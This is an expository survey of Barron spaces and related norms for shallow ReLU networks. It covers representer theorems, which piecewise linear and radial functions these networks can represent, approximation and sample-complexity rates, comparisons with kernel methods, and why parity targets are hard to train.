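Several groups defined nearly the same space in different ways, and their names for it are not interchangeable. Bach's F₁, from *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, consists of functions f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b), where μ is a signed measure on a fixed set of inner weights and biases. The norm of f is the smallest total variation (total positive mass plus total negative mass) of any μ that represents f. A finite network corresponds to a measure concentrated on finitely many points, and the norm depends on the network's total outer weight, not its number of neurons.

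For ReLU neurons normalised to ‖w‖₁ + |b| = 1, F₁ and the Barron space coincide, with equal norms. *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks* (2020) writes the norm both as an average of |a| times the length of the inner parameters and as a total variation on the sphere. Papers in this line of work usually use the Euclidean length, √(‖w‖² + b²), instead of ‖w‖₁ + |b|. This choice can change the norm by a factor of up to √(d + 1), about 10 for 100 inputs. For example, the weights of the neuron σ((x_1 + … + x_100)/10) have Euclidean length 1, but their absolute values sum to 10. A bound that is independent of the dimension in one convention may therefore contain a factor of √d in the other.

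Variation spaces generalise the construction to any set of basic functions, called a dictionary. The weighted averages of the dictionary's members and their negatives, together with the limits of these averages, form a convex set. The variation norm of f is the smallest factor by which this set must be scaled to contain f. Bach credits the idea to Kurková and Sanguineti, among others. *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), by Siegel and Xu, studies dictionaries of neurons. For normalised ReLU neurons on a bounded domain, the variation space is again F₁, so *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* (2023) calls F₁ the variation space. Siegel and Xu left open whether variation spaces are useful for any particular application.

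### Leaving the bias out of the penalty

Weight decay often applies to the weights but not the biases, which gives a different measure of size. Ongie and Parhi also leave unpenalised a skip connection, an affine term w_0·x − b_0 added to the network's output. The penalty on one neuron is (a² + ‖w‖²)/2, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Rescaling the neuron keeps the product |a|‖w‖ fixed, and the penalty is smallest when |a| = ‖w‖, where it equals the product. For example, the neuron 3σ(12x) has a penalty of 76.5, but rewriting it as 6σ(6x) reduces the penalty to 36. Minimising the total penalty over all ways to write a function therefore gives the least sum of |a_k|‖w_k‖, which is a path norm without the biases.

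Because affine functions are free, only the bends of f matter. Since σ(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the neurons σ(w·x − b) and σ(−w·x + b) differ by an affine function, so one can index neurons by the hyperplanes on which they bend. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019), by Ongie and colleagues, showed that once this duplication is gone, each function has exactly one representing measure. The cost is the total variation of that measure, with no need to search for the best representation. It has the formula

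R(f) = c_d ‖ℛ(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f‖.

Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in all d directions. The Radon transform ℛ replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes, the bars stand for total variation, and c_d is a constant. The Laplacian of a single neuron is zero except on the hyperplane where the neuron bends. The remaining operations measure how much of the bending belongs to each hyperplane, and include the filter used in computed tomography to reconstruct an image from X-ray measurements. With three inputs, the formula applies the Laplacian twice and integrates over planes. With one input, R(f) is the total variation of f′, without the factor 1 + |t|. Parhi and Nowak developed the function space associated with R(f), which Ongie and Parhi call the functions of second-order Radon bounded variation.

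*Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) notes that R is only a seminorm, because it is zero for affine functions. If R is finite for f, an infinitely wide network represents f exactly on the whole space. On a bounded domain, the Radon formula does not apply directly because f has many extensions to the whole space, so the paper develops further tools.

The table compares these measures on the triangle and on a copy of it centred at 10.

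| Measure | Cost of one neuron | Triangle on [−1, 1] | Triangle on [−2, 2] | Triangle centred at 10, on [0, 20] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron norm | \|a\|(‖w‖₁ + \|b\|) | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| F₁ with Euclidean length | \|a\|√(‖w‖² + b²) | 3 | 4.8 | 40.2 |
| Radon seminorm | \|a\|‖w‖ | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm with power 1 or more | – | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Moving the triangle leaves the Radon seminorm unchanged, but the norms that count the bias grow with its distance from the origin. On a bounded domain, the Barron and Radon conditions admit the same functions, because a neuron that bends inside a ball of radius r has |b| ≤ r‖w‖, so its bias adds at most a fixed factor. On the whole line, they admit different functions. For example, the sum of triangles of height 2^(−k) placed at the points 4^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, has Radon seminorm 4, but the norms that count the bias are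 infinite.

Counting the bias in the norm also affects which function a network fits to data. Suppose that, with one input, the slope must rise by s between two neighbouring data points. A network can do this with one corner at t or with several smaller corners whose weighted average position is t. If weight decay leaves out the biases, the penalty is s in every case. If it includes them, a slope change of s at t has penalty s√(1 + t²), which is strictly convex in t, so the single corner has a strictly smaller penalty than any split. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) tested this by training networks of 200 hidden neurons with and without the biases in the penalty. Including them gave a sparse fit, as the theory predicts.

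### A union of kernel spaces

E and colleagues prove that the Barron space is also the union of RKHSs, one for each fixed distribution π of normalised inner weights and biases (w, b). In the RKHS for π, the squared norm of f is the minimum of ∫ a(w, b)² dπ over the outer weights a that produce f. Wu's notes add that ‖f‖_B is the smallest of the RKHS norms of f.

The RKHS of any π lies in the Barron space because the average of |a| is at most its root mean square. Conversely, for any f in the Barron space, we can choose π so that every neuron has the same strength M, as in the argument about the exponent. Then |a| = M everywhere, and f belongs to the RKHS of that π with norm at most M. The right π depends on f. A single neuron σ(v·x) has norm 1 if π puts all its mass on v. If π is uniform over all directions, a would need an infinitely high spike at v, and the notes give the neuron's RKHS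 norm as infinite. Wu therefore describes a two-layer network as a kernel method that adapts its kernel to the target. An ordinary kernel method has to fix π beforehand, so the lower bounds for fixed features apply to it.

### Why finitely many neurons suffice for finite data

An infinite-dimensional space would be of little practical use if fitting data over it required infinitely wide networks. A representer theorem rules this out. In the version that Ongie and Parhi prove, there are N distinct data points that do not all lie on one hyperplane, and the task is to minimise

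loss(f(x_1), …, f(x_N)) + λR(f)

over all functions with finite R, where λ > 0 and the loss satisfies mild conditions. Some minimiser is a network with at most N ReLU neurons plus an affine function. Moreover, any network with at least N neurons that attains the global minimum of the loss plus λ times weight decay, with biases and skip connection unpenalised, is a minimiser over the whole space. With 1,000 data points, widening the network beyond 1,000 neurons cannot lower the optimum. Parhi and Nowak proved the first result of this type for shallow networks in 2021.

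The bound of N neurons comes from a geometric argument. The loss depends on f only through its values at the N data points, so each neuron can be treated as a vector of N values. Ignoring the affine part, let r be the norm of a minimiser. Its vector of values, divided by r, lies on the boundary of the convex hull of the neurons' vectors and their negatives, since otherwise a function with a smaller norm would fit equally well. Any boundary point of this hull is a weighted average of at most N of its extreme points, and the corresponding neurons form a network with the same fit and the same norm.

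The theorem guarantees that at least one such minimiser exists, but others may have more corners, as in the example of the rising slope. It also applies only to global minima, which training may not find.

### Other activations and other weights

Most activation functions are not positively homogeneous, so the norm must be defined differently for them. A logistic neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs 1/2 for every input, but |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|) is zero, so constants would have norm zero. E and colleagues therefore use |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b| + 1). This norm does depend on the exponent p. They prefer it to F₁ for such activations because F₁ counts only the outer weight. A nearly flat tanh neuron then contributes as much to the F₁ norm as the sharpest one allowed, which makes the bounds for simple functions loose.

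Changing the activation changes the space, but often in a predictable direction. Heeringa, Spek and colleagues (2023), in *Embeddings between Barron spaces with higher order activation functions*, replace each neuron of a network with a small network that uses the other activation. Take the squared ReLU, for which

σ(z)² = 2 ∫_0^c σ(z − u) du whenever |z| ≤ c.

A squared neuron is thus a continuous combination of ordinary ReLU neurons with shifted biases. If ‖w‖₁ + |b| = c, these neurons have total strength at most 2∫_0^c (c + u) du = 3c². The neuron counts for c² in the squared ReLU's own norm, so the ReLU norm is at most three times as large. In the same way, the space for max(0, t)^k contains the space for every higher power. The ReLU space also contains the space of any continuously differentiable activation whose second derivative has a finite integral in absolute value, such as the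 logistic function or softplus, log(1 + e^t). The reverse inclusion fails because a smooth activation with bounded slope produces only functions with a continuous gradient, and the triangle's gradient is not continuous.

Wu's inequalities locate the ReLU space between two spectral ones. Let F_s be the space with Fourier weight (1 + |ω|)^s, where |ω| stands for the largest value of |ω·x| on the domain and the norm is the least over all extensions. Then for every δ between 0 and 1, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension,

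δ‖f‖_(F_(1−δ)) ≤ ‖f‖_B ≤ ‖f‖_(F_2).

For the lower bound, Wu multiplies a single neuron by a cutoff that falls smoothly to zero outside the domain. The Fourier transform of the product is nonzero only along the direction of w and decays like 1/|ω|² because of the neuron's corner. Weighted by |ω|^(1−δ), its integral is of order 1/δ, which diverges as δ goes to 0. The triangle shows that the lower bound fails at δ = 0, and the exponent 2 in the upper bound cannot be lowered either. A gap of a full power of the frequency remains between the two bounds, and no choice of exponent makes a spectral norm equivalent to the Barron norm.

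Lu and Zhang treat the activation and the weighting as separate choices. Their generalised Barron space consists of the functions ∫ σ(w·x + b) dρ(w, b), where σ may now be almost any activation, with norm

inf ∫ φ(‖w‖₁ + |b|) d|ρ|(w, b).

The weight φ must be positive and non-decreasing, and it must grow at least as fast as the activation. The resulting space is always a Banach space. Taking σ(t) = e^(2πit) and φ(t) = (1 + t)^s gives the spectral Barron space of order s, for s ≥ 1. Taking the ReLU and φ(t) = 1 + t gives the Barron space, with norms that agree within a factor of 2.

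For the ReLU, replacing φ with 1 + t⁵ or e^t gives the same functions, since one can rescale all inner weights to a fixed size before applying φ. For a smooth activation, a faster-growing φ changes the space by requiring its functions to have more bounded derivatives. The Weierstrass example above, which has one bounded derivative but not two, belongs to the space of the sine activation with φ(t) = 1 + t. In their numerical experiments, Lu and Zhang change φ in the penalty to obtain networks of different smoothness with the same activation.

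## Which functions lie inside and outside the Barron space

A function of one variable is in the Barron space exactly when its slope has finite total variation. With more variables, one can rarely compute the norm by hand, and two partial tests are easier to use. The first shows that a function is in the space if it is smooth enough, and the second rules out functions with kinks (points where the function is not differentiable) of the wrong shape.

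Barron space contains every finite two-layer network and every infinite sum of neurons with finite total strength. For example, if q_1, q_2, … lists the rational numbers between 0 and 1, the sum of 2^(−k) σ(x − q_k) has total strength at most 2 and a kink at every q_k. *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) points out that a countable sum of neurons is always either affine or kinked. A smooth, non-affine function such as x² therefore needs a continuum of neurons.

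### Smooth functions

On a bounded domain with a smooth boundary, f belongs to the Barron space if its derivatives up to some whole order above d/2 + 2 are square-integrable, because such an f extends to the whole space with a finite Fourier norm of weight 1 + |ω|². Under this condition, the order must be at least 4 with three inputs and 53 with 100, one more in each case than under Barron's 1993 condition. An infinitely smooth function therefore belongs to the Barron space on every bounded set.

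Functions can need more smoothness to lie in the Barron space as the dimension d grows. Consider the bump that equals (1 − |x|²)^k inside the unit ball and zero outside, whose edge is smoother for larger k. Ongie and colleagues proved in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* that for odd d ≥ 3 its Radon seminorm is finite exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2. For k = 2, the seminorm is 46.3 when d = 3 and infinite when d = 5, even though the gradient is continuous in both cases. Shrinking the bump to radius ε at the same height multiplies the seminorm by 1/ε, so for k = 2 and d = 3 a spike of radius 0.01 has seminorm 4,630. Weight decay therefore does not favour fitting data with a narrow spike at each point.

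If g is a Barron function of k variables, then f(x) = g(x_1, …, x_k) is a Barron function of all d variables with the same norm. A smooth function that depends on only 3 of its 100 inputs therefore needs 4 derivatives rather than 53. By contrast, some Fourier norms require f to have an ordinary integrable Fourier transform on the whole space. *Some observations on high-dimensional partial differential equations with Barron data* (2020) notes that such a norm is infinite for every nonzero f of this form, because f does not decay in the unused directions.

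### Radial functions

The Euclidean norm |x| has a kink at the origin, so it fails Barron's Fourier condition, but it is a Barron function. Average σ(w·x) over all unit vectors w. By symmetry the result depends only on |x|, and it doubles when x doubles, so it is a multiple of |x|:

|x| = c_d · average of σ(w·x) over unit vectors w.

The constant c_d is 4 for three inputs, about 25 for 100, and grows like √(2πd). It bounds the norm if one measures weights by Euclidean length. With ‖w‖₁ instead, the same average has strength exactly 2d.

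The Barron norm overstates how hard |x| is to approximate. For 100 inputs on the unit ball, the norm is 25, and the direct theorem gives about 62,500 neurons for an error of 0.1. But averaging m neurons with random directions needs far fewer. At each x the variance of a single draw is at most (π − 1)|x|², so the root-mean-square relative error is at most 1.47/√m, and 215 neurons bring it below 10% for every d. The direct theorem gives a larger count because it uses only the largest possible output of a neuron. In high dimension a random direction is nearly perpendicular to x, so the neuron's output is usually far smaller.

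Averaging over directions produces other radial functions. E and Wojtowytsch average exp(−(ν·x)²/2) over a standard normal vector ν and get 1/√(1 + |x|²), which tends to zero in every direction and has a Barron norm of order at most √d. They leave open whether a nonzero Barron function can vanish outside a bounded set. A finite two-layer network of two or more variables cannot do so unless it is zero everywhere.

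For odd d, the norm that counts the biases is also finite for the bumps above. The Radon formula weights each hyperplane by an integral over it of derivatives of the bump, so hyperplanes that miss the ball get zero weight and all the biases are at most 1 in absolute value. Setting x_3 = 0 in the three-variable bump gives a two-variable example, which equals (1 − x_1² − x_2²)² inside the unit disk and zero outside.

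On the whole space, Barron functions must also satisfy a growth condition. E and Wojtowytsch proved that every Barron function is the sum of a bounded function and a function h that satisfies h(rx) = rh(x) for r > 0, so a function that grows like √|x| is not one. The function sin x is also not Barron on the whole line, although it is on every bounded interval.

### Folds run along whole hyperplanes

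The graph of a single ReLU neuron folds along an entire hyperplane, by the same amount everywhere. E and Wojtowytsch's structure theorem shows that much of this rigidity remains in infinitely wide networks, so they cannot combine folds into arbitrary patterns.

Every Barron function is a countable sum f = f_0 + f_1 + f_2 + …, where f_0 has a continuous gradient. Each later piece f_i varies in only k_i directions and has a continuous gradient except along one affine subspace of dimension d − k_i. With three inputs (d = 3), a neuron has k = 1 and a kink along a plane, √(x_1² + x_2²) has k = 2 and a kink along a line, and |x| has k = 3 and a kink at a point.

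To see why, represent f by a signed measure μ on normalised neurons, as in Bach's F₁. Let the slope of f in a direction v jump at x, from just before x to just after it. Only neurons that fold at x can cause the jump, and E and Wojtowytsch compute its size as

J(x) = ∫ |w·v| dμ(w, b), taken over the neurons with w·x + b = 0.

A kink at x therefore requires μ to put mass on the neurons whose folds pass through x. Because the total mass is finite, only finitely many single neurons can have mass above any given ε, so only countably many have positive mass. With these removed, the same argument shows that only countably many circles of neurons on the sphere of normalised parameters have positive mass, because two different circles share at most two points and those points now have no mass. After these circles are removed, the argument repeats for spheres of each higher dimension in turn. The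 neurons on each circle or sphere have folds that share an affine subspace, and the corresponding piece of the function has its kink there. The exception is a family of parallel folds, which share no point and leave no kink. What remains after the last step has a continuous gradient.

The jump formula also gives a test that is easy to apply. Pick a surface S inside the domain and average the jump across S over a patch of it. A fold that merely crosses S meets it in a set of zero area and contributes nothing to the average. Only folds that overlap S count, and there are two cases:

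- If S is a sphere or another surface with no flat part, no fold overlaps it, so the average jump is zero on every patch.
- If S is a hyperplane, every patch has the same average jump, namely the total weight of the neurons that fold along S.

So the space excludes a function that bends by a fixed angle along a sphere, and one whose fold along a hyperplane ends inside the domain. The theorem also excludes fractal kink sets, since the dimension of the kink set must be a whole number. The functions below are defined on a domain with the relevant kinks in its interior.

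| Function | Where it has kinks | Barron function? |
|---|---|---|
| max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + σ(x_2 − x_1) | the line x_1 = x_2 | yes |
| max(x_1, x_2, x_3) | three half-planes that meet in a line | no |
| σ(x_1)σ(x_2) | two half-lines that meet at the origin | no |
| σ(\|x\| − 1), the distance to the unit ball | the unit sphere | no |
| σ(x_2 − x_1²) | a parabola | no |

The third row shows that the product of two Barron functions need not be a Barron function, although it always is for functions of one variable on a bounded interval. The function in the last row becomes the single neuron σ(y_2) in the coordinates y_1 = x_1 and y_2 = x_2 − x_1², so membership in the space depends on the choice of input coordinates. E and Wojtowytsch proved that, among smooth changes of coordinates with a smooth inverse, only affine ones keep every Barron function in the space. How to preprocess the inputs is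 therefore a substantive modelling decision when fitting a shallow network.

Membership in Barron space is also not a local property, unlike ordinary smoothness. For example, suppose the plane is cut along the half-line x_1 = 0, x_2 ≥ 0, and f equals σ(x_2) to the right of the cut and zero elsewhere. Then f agrees with a Barron function near every point of the cut plane. But its fold along x_2 = 0 stops at the origin, so f is not a Barron function on the whole cut plane.

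### The pyramid

The simplest function to fail the test on a bounded base is the pyramid p(x) = max(0, 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|). It has height 1 at the origin and is zero outside a diamond. Seen from above, its kinks are the four edges of the diamond and the two diagonals:

```
              (0,1)
                .
               /|\
              / | \
             /  |  \
  (-1,0)    <---+--->    (1,0)
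             \  |  /
              \ | /
               \|/
                '
              (0,-1)
```

On the disk of radius 2, the line x_1 = 0 shows that p is not a Barron function. Where |x_2| < 1, the slope of p in the x_1 direction drops from 1 to −1 across the line, a jump of −2. Where |x_2| > 1, p is zero on both sides, so there is no jump. A Barron function would have the same average jump on both stretches of the line. The same argument applies to the edges of the diamond, since the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 continues past the corners but the jump in slope does not.

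A network with two hidden layers represents p exactly on the whole plane, using five neurons:

p(x) = σ(1 − σ(x_1) − σ(−x_1) − σ(x_2) − σ(−x_2)).

The first hidden layer computes |x_1| + |x_2| with four neurons, and the second cuts off the negative part.

The obstruction depends on the domain. It disappears on the square [−1, 1]², where all six folds run from one side to another and p equals 1 − |x_1| − |x_2| plus the four corner terms σ(±x_1 ± x_2 − 1). This is a two-layer network with eight neurons and a constant. Universal approximation still lets two-layer networks come arbitrarily close to p on the disk of radius 2, but by the inverse theorem their path norms must grow without bound as the error goes to zero. In practice this means large weights that nearly cancel, which weight decay penalises.

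Ongie and colleagues had shown by a Fourier argument that the pyramid has an infinite Radon seminorm on the plane. Their result covers most, but not all, piecewise linear functions that vanish outside a bounded set. They conjectured that a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces has a finite Radon seminorm only if it is a finite two-layer network. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (McCarty, 2023) proved the conjecture. The main step is to merge the two neurons that share each fold and then show that a nonzero measure with no mass on any single neuron cannot produce a piecewise linear function. With one input, the measure of an interval is the change in slope across it. This is zero inside each linear piece, and the countably many corners have no mass either, so the measure is zero.

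No nonzero finite two-layer network of two or more variables vanishes outside a bounded set, so McCarty's theorem excludes from the Barron space every nonzero piecewise linear function that, like the pyramid, does. Infinitely wide networks can represent smooth and cone-shaped functions that finite ones cannot, but no additional piecewise linear functions.

### Folding a thin sheet

If one only wants a good approximation, whether it matters that a function lies outside the Barron space depends on how one measures the error. Nima Rezaei and Stephan Wojtowytsch studied this in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (July 2026) for problems of finding a function of least energy.

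They first prove that the Hessian of a Barron function, its matrix of second derivatives, is a measure. The measure may concentrate on folds, but its total over a bounded region, the total bending, is finite. This is because one neuron aσ(w·x + b) contributes |a|‖w‖ per unit area of its fold, and the fold is a hyperplane, which has limited area inside a ball. In the plane, the total bending inside a disk of radius R is at most 2R times the function's Barron norm. Finite total bending is necessary but not sufficient, since the pyramid's total bending is 16 (each diagonal contributes 4 and each edge 2) and it is not a Barron function.

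A second result sharpens the structure theorem for two inputs. If f is a Barron function whose second derivatives are square-integrable away from some closed set of locally finite length, then all the folds of f lie on complete straight lines within the domain, and only finitely many of them pass near any given point. The general theorem also allows cone points such as the one in |x|. The extra assumption rules them out, because the second derivatives of |x| are of size 1/|x|, and the integral of 1/|x|² over a disk around the origin is infinite.

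The application is a flat elastic ring with inner radius r and outer radius R, held at height zero along both edges. The energy of a height function u has three parts:

- the integral of the squared second derivatives away from the folds, for bending;
- a constant μ times a penalty for stretching, which is smallest if u has slope 1 or −1 along each radius and no slope around the ring;
- a constant λ times the total length of the folds.

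The height has to rise and fall again between the edges, and a sheet with a circular ridge halfway across does this. With r = 14, R = 15, λ = 0.1 and μ = 40, this sheet's energy is about 9.5. Barron functions can fold only along straight lines, and Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that every Barron function has an energy at least 2π/49, or 0.13, above that of the best radially symmetric sheet, a gap of about 1.3%.

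The proof follows the sheet along each ray from the inner edge to the outer. A ray's contribution is small only if the ray crosses exactly one fold, in the middle third of the ring. With straight lines, at least a seventh of directions fail this condition for a ring this narrow. Each failing ray contributes at least 1 more than the best radial profile, and each of the others contributes at most 1/7 less in the estimate. The average excess is then at least 1/7 − (6/7)(1/7) = 1/49.

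This floor also applies to finite two-layer networks, so neither more width nor better training gets below it. A second hidden layer removes it, at least with infinite width, because the circular ridge is a composition of two Barron functions, |x| followed by a function of one variable with a single corner.

If the energy depends only on u and its first derivatives, the gap usually disappears. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch show that for a continuous integrand on a bounded domain, the infimum of the energy over Barron functions equals the infimum over Lipschitz functions. Averaging a Lipschitz function over small balls gives a smooth function, which is therefore Barron on the domain. As the balls shrink, its gradient stays bounded and converges to the original gradient almost everywhere, so the energy converges too. The same holds with prescribed boundary values, provided that some Barron function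 attains them. The pyramid therefore doesn't prevent shallow networks from approaching the minimum of such an energy. However, the theorem doesn't bound the norms of the approximating functions, so it gives no estimate of the required width.

Continuity of the integrand matters even with one input. Consider the energy

∫_0^1 u²/x³ dx + the largest value of | |u′| − 1 |.

A sawtooth with slopes ±1 and ever smaller teeth towards x = 0 can make the energy arbitrarily small. The slope of a Barron function has finite total variation, so it cannot switch between 1 and −1 infinitely often, and it has a limit at 0. The energy's first term is finite only if that limit is 0, and then the second term is at least 1. The infimum of the energy is therefore 0 over Lipschitz functions and 1 over Barron functions. The same gap arises for any numerical method whose functions have slopes of finite total variation,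 which includes many classical methods.

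## What the dimension-free guarantee does and does not promise

For a function f in the Barron space, the direct theorem guarantees that some network with m neurons approximates f with a root-mean-square error of about ‖f‖_B/√m. It does not establish whether a better rate is possible, how much data one needs to fit such a network, whether a kernel method would do as well, or whether training finds the network. The bound is also of little use if ‖f‖_B is very large.

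### The sharp approximation rate

The error can fall slightly faster than m^(−1/2). Bach had already obtained the rate m^(−1/2−3/(2d)) for ReLU networks on the unit ball of the Barron space. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, proved that no better exponent is possible while the weights stay bounded. At this rate, the error falls like m^(−1.25) for d = 2 and like m^(−0.515) for d = 100.

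The extra term comes from replacing part of the random sampling with interpolation. A normalised neuron has d free parameters, d − 1 for its direction and one for its bias. The set of parameters can be divided into m cells of side about m^(−1/d). Inside each cell, linear interpolation between d + 1 fixed neurons approximates every other neuron with an error of order m^(−3/(2d)). The power 3/2 appears because the derivative of a ReLU neuron with respect to its parameters is a step, and moving a step by δ changes it by √δ in root mean square. Only the interpolation errors still need random sampling. They have size m^(−3/(2d)) rather than 1, so averaging m of them leaves an error of m^(−1/2) · m^(−3/(2d)).

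For the lower bound, let m = N^d. Siegel and Xu choose N^(d−1) well-separated directions and, for each direction, N parallel strips of width about 1/N. Each strip holds a ridge of height about 1/N. The slopes are of order one, so every ridge has a bounded Barron norm, and its root-mean-square size is 1/N times √(1/N), which is m^(−3/(2d)). The ridges are nearly perpendicular to one another. Up to a constant factor, the Barron ball contains all their weighted averages, and 2^m balls can cover these averages only if their radius is at least of order m^(−1/2) · m^(−3/(2d)). Encoding a network of m neurons with bounded weights takes about m log m bits, so the approximation error of such networks cannot be smaller than this radius by more than a logarithmic factor.

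The metric entropy therefore has the same exponent as the approximation rate. Specifying a function in the unit ball to within ε takes about ε^(−2d/(d+3)) bits. For d = 100 this is about ε^(−1.94), compared with ε^(−100) for Lipschitz functions. The ridges also imply that any method whose m parameters depend continuously on the target, even one that uses deep networks, has a worst-case error on the ball of at least order m^(−1/2−3/(2d)).

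In high dimension, the gain over m^(−1/2) is small. With a million neurons and 100 inputs, the extra factor m^(−0.015) is 0.81. Siegel and Xu warn that the constants in their bounds may be quite large, and a constant above 1.23 would cancel this gain. The plain bound ‖f‖_B/√m is therefore often more useful.

### How many samples a Barron ball needs

The Rademacher complexity of a Barron ball grows only like √(log d) with the dimension. To see this, take n points x_1, …, x_n in the cube [0, 1]^d, random signs s_i, and all functions with ‖f‖_B ≤ Q. Such a function is an average of neurons of strength at most Q. Its correlation with the signs, (1/n) Σ s_i f(x_i), is therefore at most that of the best single neuron:

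Q · max |(1/n) Σ s_i σ(w·x_i + b)|, over all w and b with ‖w‖₁ + |b| ≤ 1.

Since σ has slope at most 1, a standard contraction inequality lets us drop it. This step and the absolute value together cost a factor of 2. What remains is linear in (w, b), so it is largest when a single weight or the bias is ±1 and the rest are zero. Only d + 1 random sums are left, and each has a typical size of at most 1/√n. The largest of them, counting both signs, is on average at most √(2 log(2d + 2)/n), so

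Rademacher complexity ≤ 2Q √(2 log(2d + 2)/n).

For Q = 1 and a million samples, the bound is 0.0065 with 100 inputs and 0.0089 with 10,000. It does not depend on the number of neurons, so a wider network with the same norm needs no more data. The logarithm appears because weights are measured by ‖w‖₁. If weights and inputs are measured by Euclidean length instead, and inputs have length at most R, the bound is 2QR/√n. For the cube, R = √d, so the bound grows as √d.

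For regression with noisy labels, the usual measure of error is the excess risk, which for squared loss is the mean squared distance between the fitted function and the true one. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, penalised the path norm and proved an excess-risk bound of order n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), even for unbounded noise such as Gaussian noise. Earlier bounds were of order √(log n/n). Liu, Dadi and Cevher also bounded the metric entropy by a multiple of ε^(−2d/(d+2)), slightly larger than the sharp order, with a constant that grows at most polynomially in d.

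According to Liu and colleagues, Parhi and Nowak showed that the best rate any estimator can achieve is n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). This exponent follows from the approximation rate. A network with m neurons has a squared approximation error of m^(−(d+3)/d), and estimating its weights adds an error of about m/n. The two errors are equal when m = n^(d/(2d+3)), which gives the stated rate.

For d = 100, these exponents are 0.505 and 0.507. They apply to the squared error, so the root-mean-square error falls only about as fast as n^(−1/4). Halving it takes about 15 times as much data, compared with about four times as many neurons.

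### Kernel methods on Barron functions

A kernel method fitted to n data points returns a combination of the n functions k(x_i, ·), where k is the kernel. These functions do not depend on the labels, so the method has n fixed features. Barron's projection argument for perpendicular waves also works for 2m nearly perpendicular ridges. For these ridges, it shows that any m fixed features have a worst-case error of at least order m^(−3/(2d)), and Siegel and Xu proved that suitable features achieve this order.

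| | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for m neurons | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.515 |
| Factor in neurons that halves the error | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Exponent for m fixed features | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Factor in features that halves the error | 2.5 | 100 | 10^20 |

Kernel methods can also use infinitely many features under a bound on the RKHS norm. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) shows that this does not help much. Suppose a function g with RKHS norm at most t is within δ of a Barron function f of norm 1. We then remove from both functions their projections onto the kernel's first n eigenfunctions, the n features that best capture the RKHS ball.

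- For the worst f, what remains of f has size at least c n^(−β), by the bound for fixed features.
- What remains of g has size at most C t n^(−α), where α depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall.
- What remains of f − g has size at most δ.

Hence δ ≥ c n^(−β) − C t n^(−α). If α > β, choosing n so that the second term is half the first shows that the error δ is at least of order t^(−β/(α−β)).

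For several kernels that arise from neural networks, E and Wojtowytsch use α = 1/4 − 3/(4d). They take β = 1/d from Barron's 1993 lower bound and get an error of order t^(−4/(d−7)), where t is the RKHS norm. But that lower bound is for Barron's Fourier class. The sharp value for the Barron ball is β = 3/(2d), which gives an error of order t^(−6/(d−9)) for d > 9. At this rate, with 100 inputs, halving the error takes an RKHS norm about 37,000 times as large.

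These are worst-case results. A kernel can still do well on a particular Barron function, since each such function lies in the RKHS of some kernel.

### A good network exists, but training may not find it

Parity functions show how far apart existence and training can be. Choose a set S of k out of d bits, and let the target be 1 if the number of ones in S is even and −1 if it is odd. With z the sum of the bits in S, the zigzag

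1 − 2σ(z) + 4σ(z − 1) − 4σ(z − 2) + … ± 4σ(z − k + 1)

equals the target at every point of {0, 1}^d. It has k + 1 neurons, counting the constant, and a path norm of 6k² − 4k + 1. For k = 50 this means 51 neurons and a norm of 14,801. The sample bound above is polynomial in d for these targets, so the obstacle is computational.

For uniformly random bits, the 2^d parity functions are orthonormal. The gradient of the mean squared error depends on the target only through the average product of the target with each derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. For any one derivative, the squares of these products over all 2^d targets add up to at most the derivative's mean square, so for a typical target the product is about 2^(−d/2) times the derivative's root mean square. With d = 100 this factor is about 10^(−15), and distinguishing the product from sampling noise takes on the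 order of 2^100 random examples. Gradient descent with fewer examples per step gets almost no signal about which bits determine the target.

Liu and colleagues describe optimisation over the Barron space as normally NP-hard. They reformulate the penalised fitting problem as a convex one, which can be solved efficiently only if the data have low rank. In such reformulations, the number of variables grows with the number of ways a hyperplane through the origin can split the data points. For 1,000 points in general position, there are 2,000 ways in two dimensions and about 10^139 in 100 dimensions.

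Wojtowytsch and E obtained a different limit, on training time, in a companion paper summarised by E and Wojtowytsch. The result assumes mean-field scaling, where the network's output is the average of its neurons' outputs. It also assumes that the initial weights have a finite mean square and that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The risk then falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean squared distance they move by time T is at most T times the initial risk. Since |a|‖w‖ is at most (a² + ‖w‖²)/2, the Barron norm of the network grows at most linearly in time.

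Networks of moderate norm cannot approximate some Lipschitz functions well. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of n random points in the cube. It is zero at all n points, but its mean over the cube is at least of order n^(−1/d). With 100 inputs and a million points, the mean is at least 2.05, in a cube whose diagonal is 10. If the points are suitably chosen, the average over them of any function of Barron norm t differs from its mean over the cube by at most Ct/√n. If such a function stays within δ of h everywhere, 2δ is at least the mean of h minus Ct/√n. Choosing n as in the kernel argument gives an error of at least order t^(−2/(d−2)). E and Wojtowytsch prove the same exponent for the root-mean-square error by replacing point values with averages over small balls.

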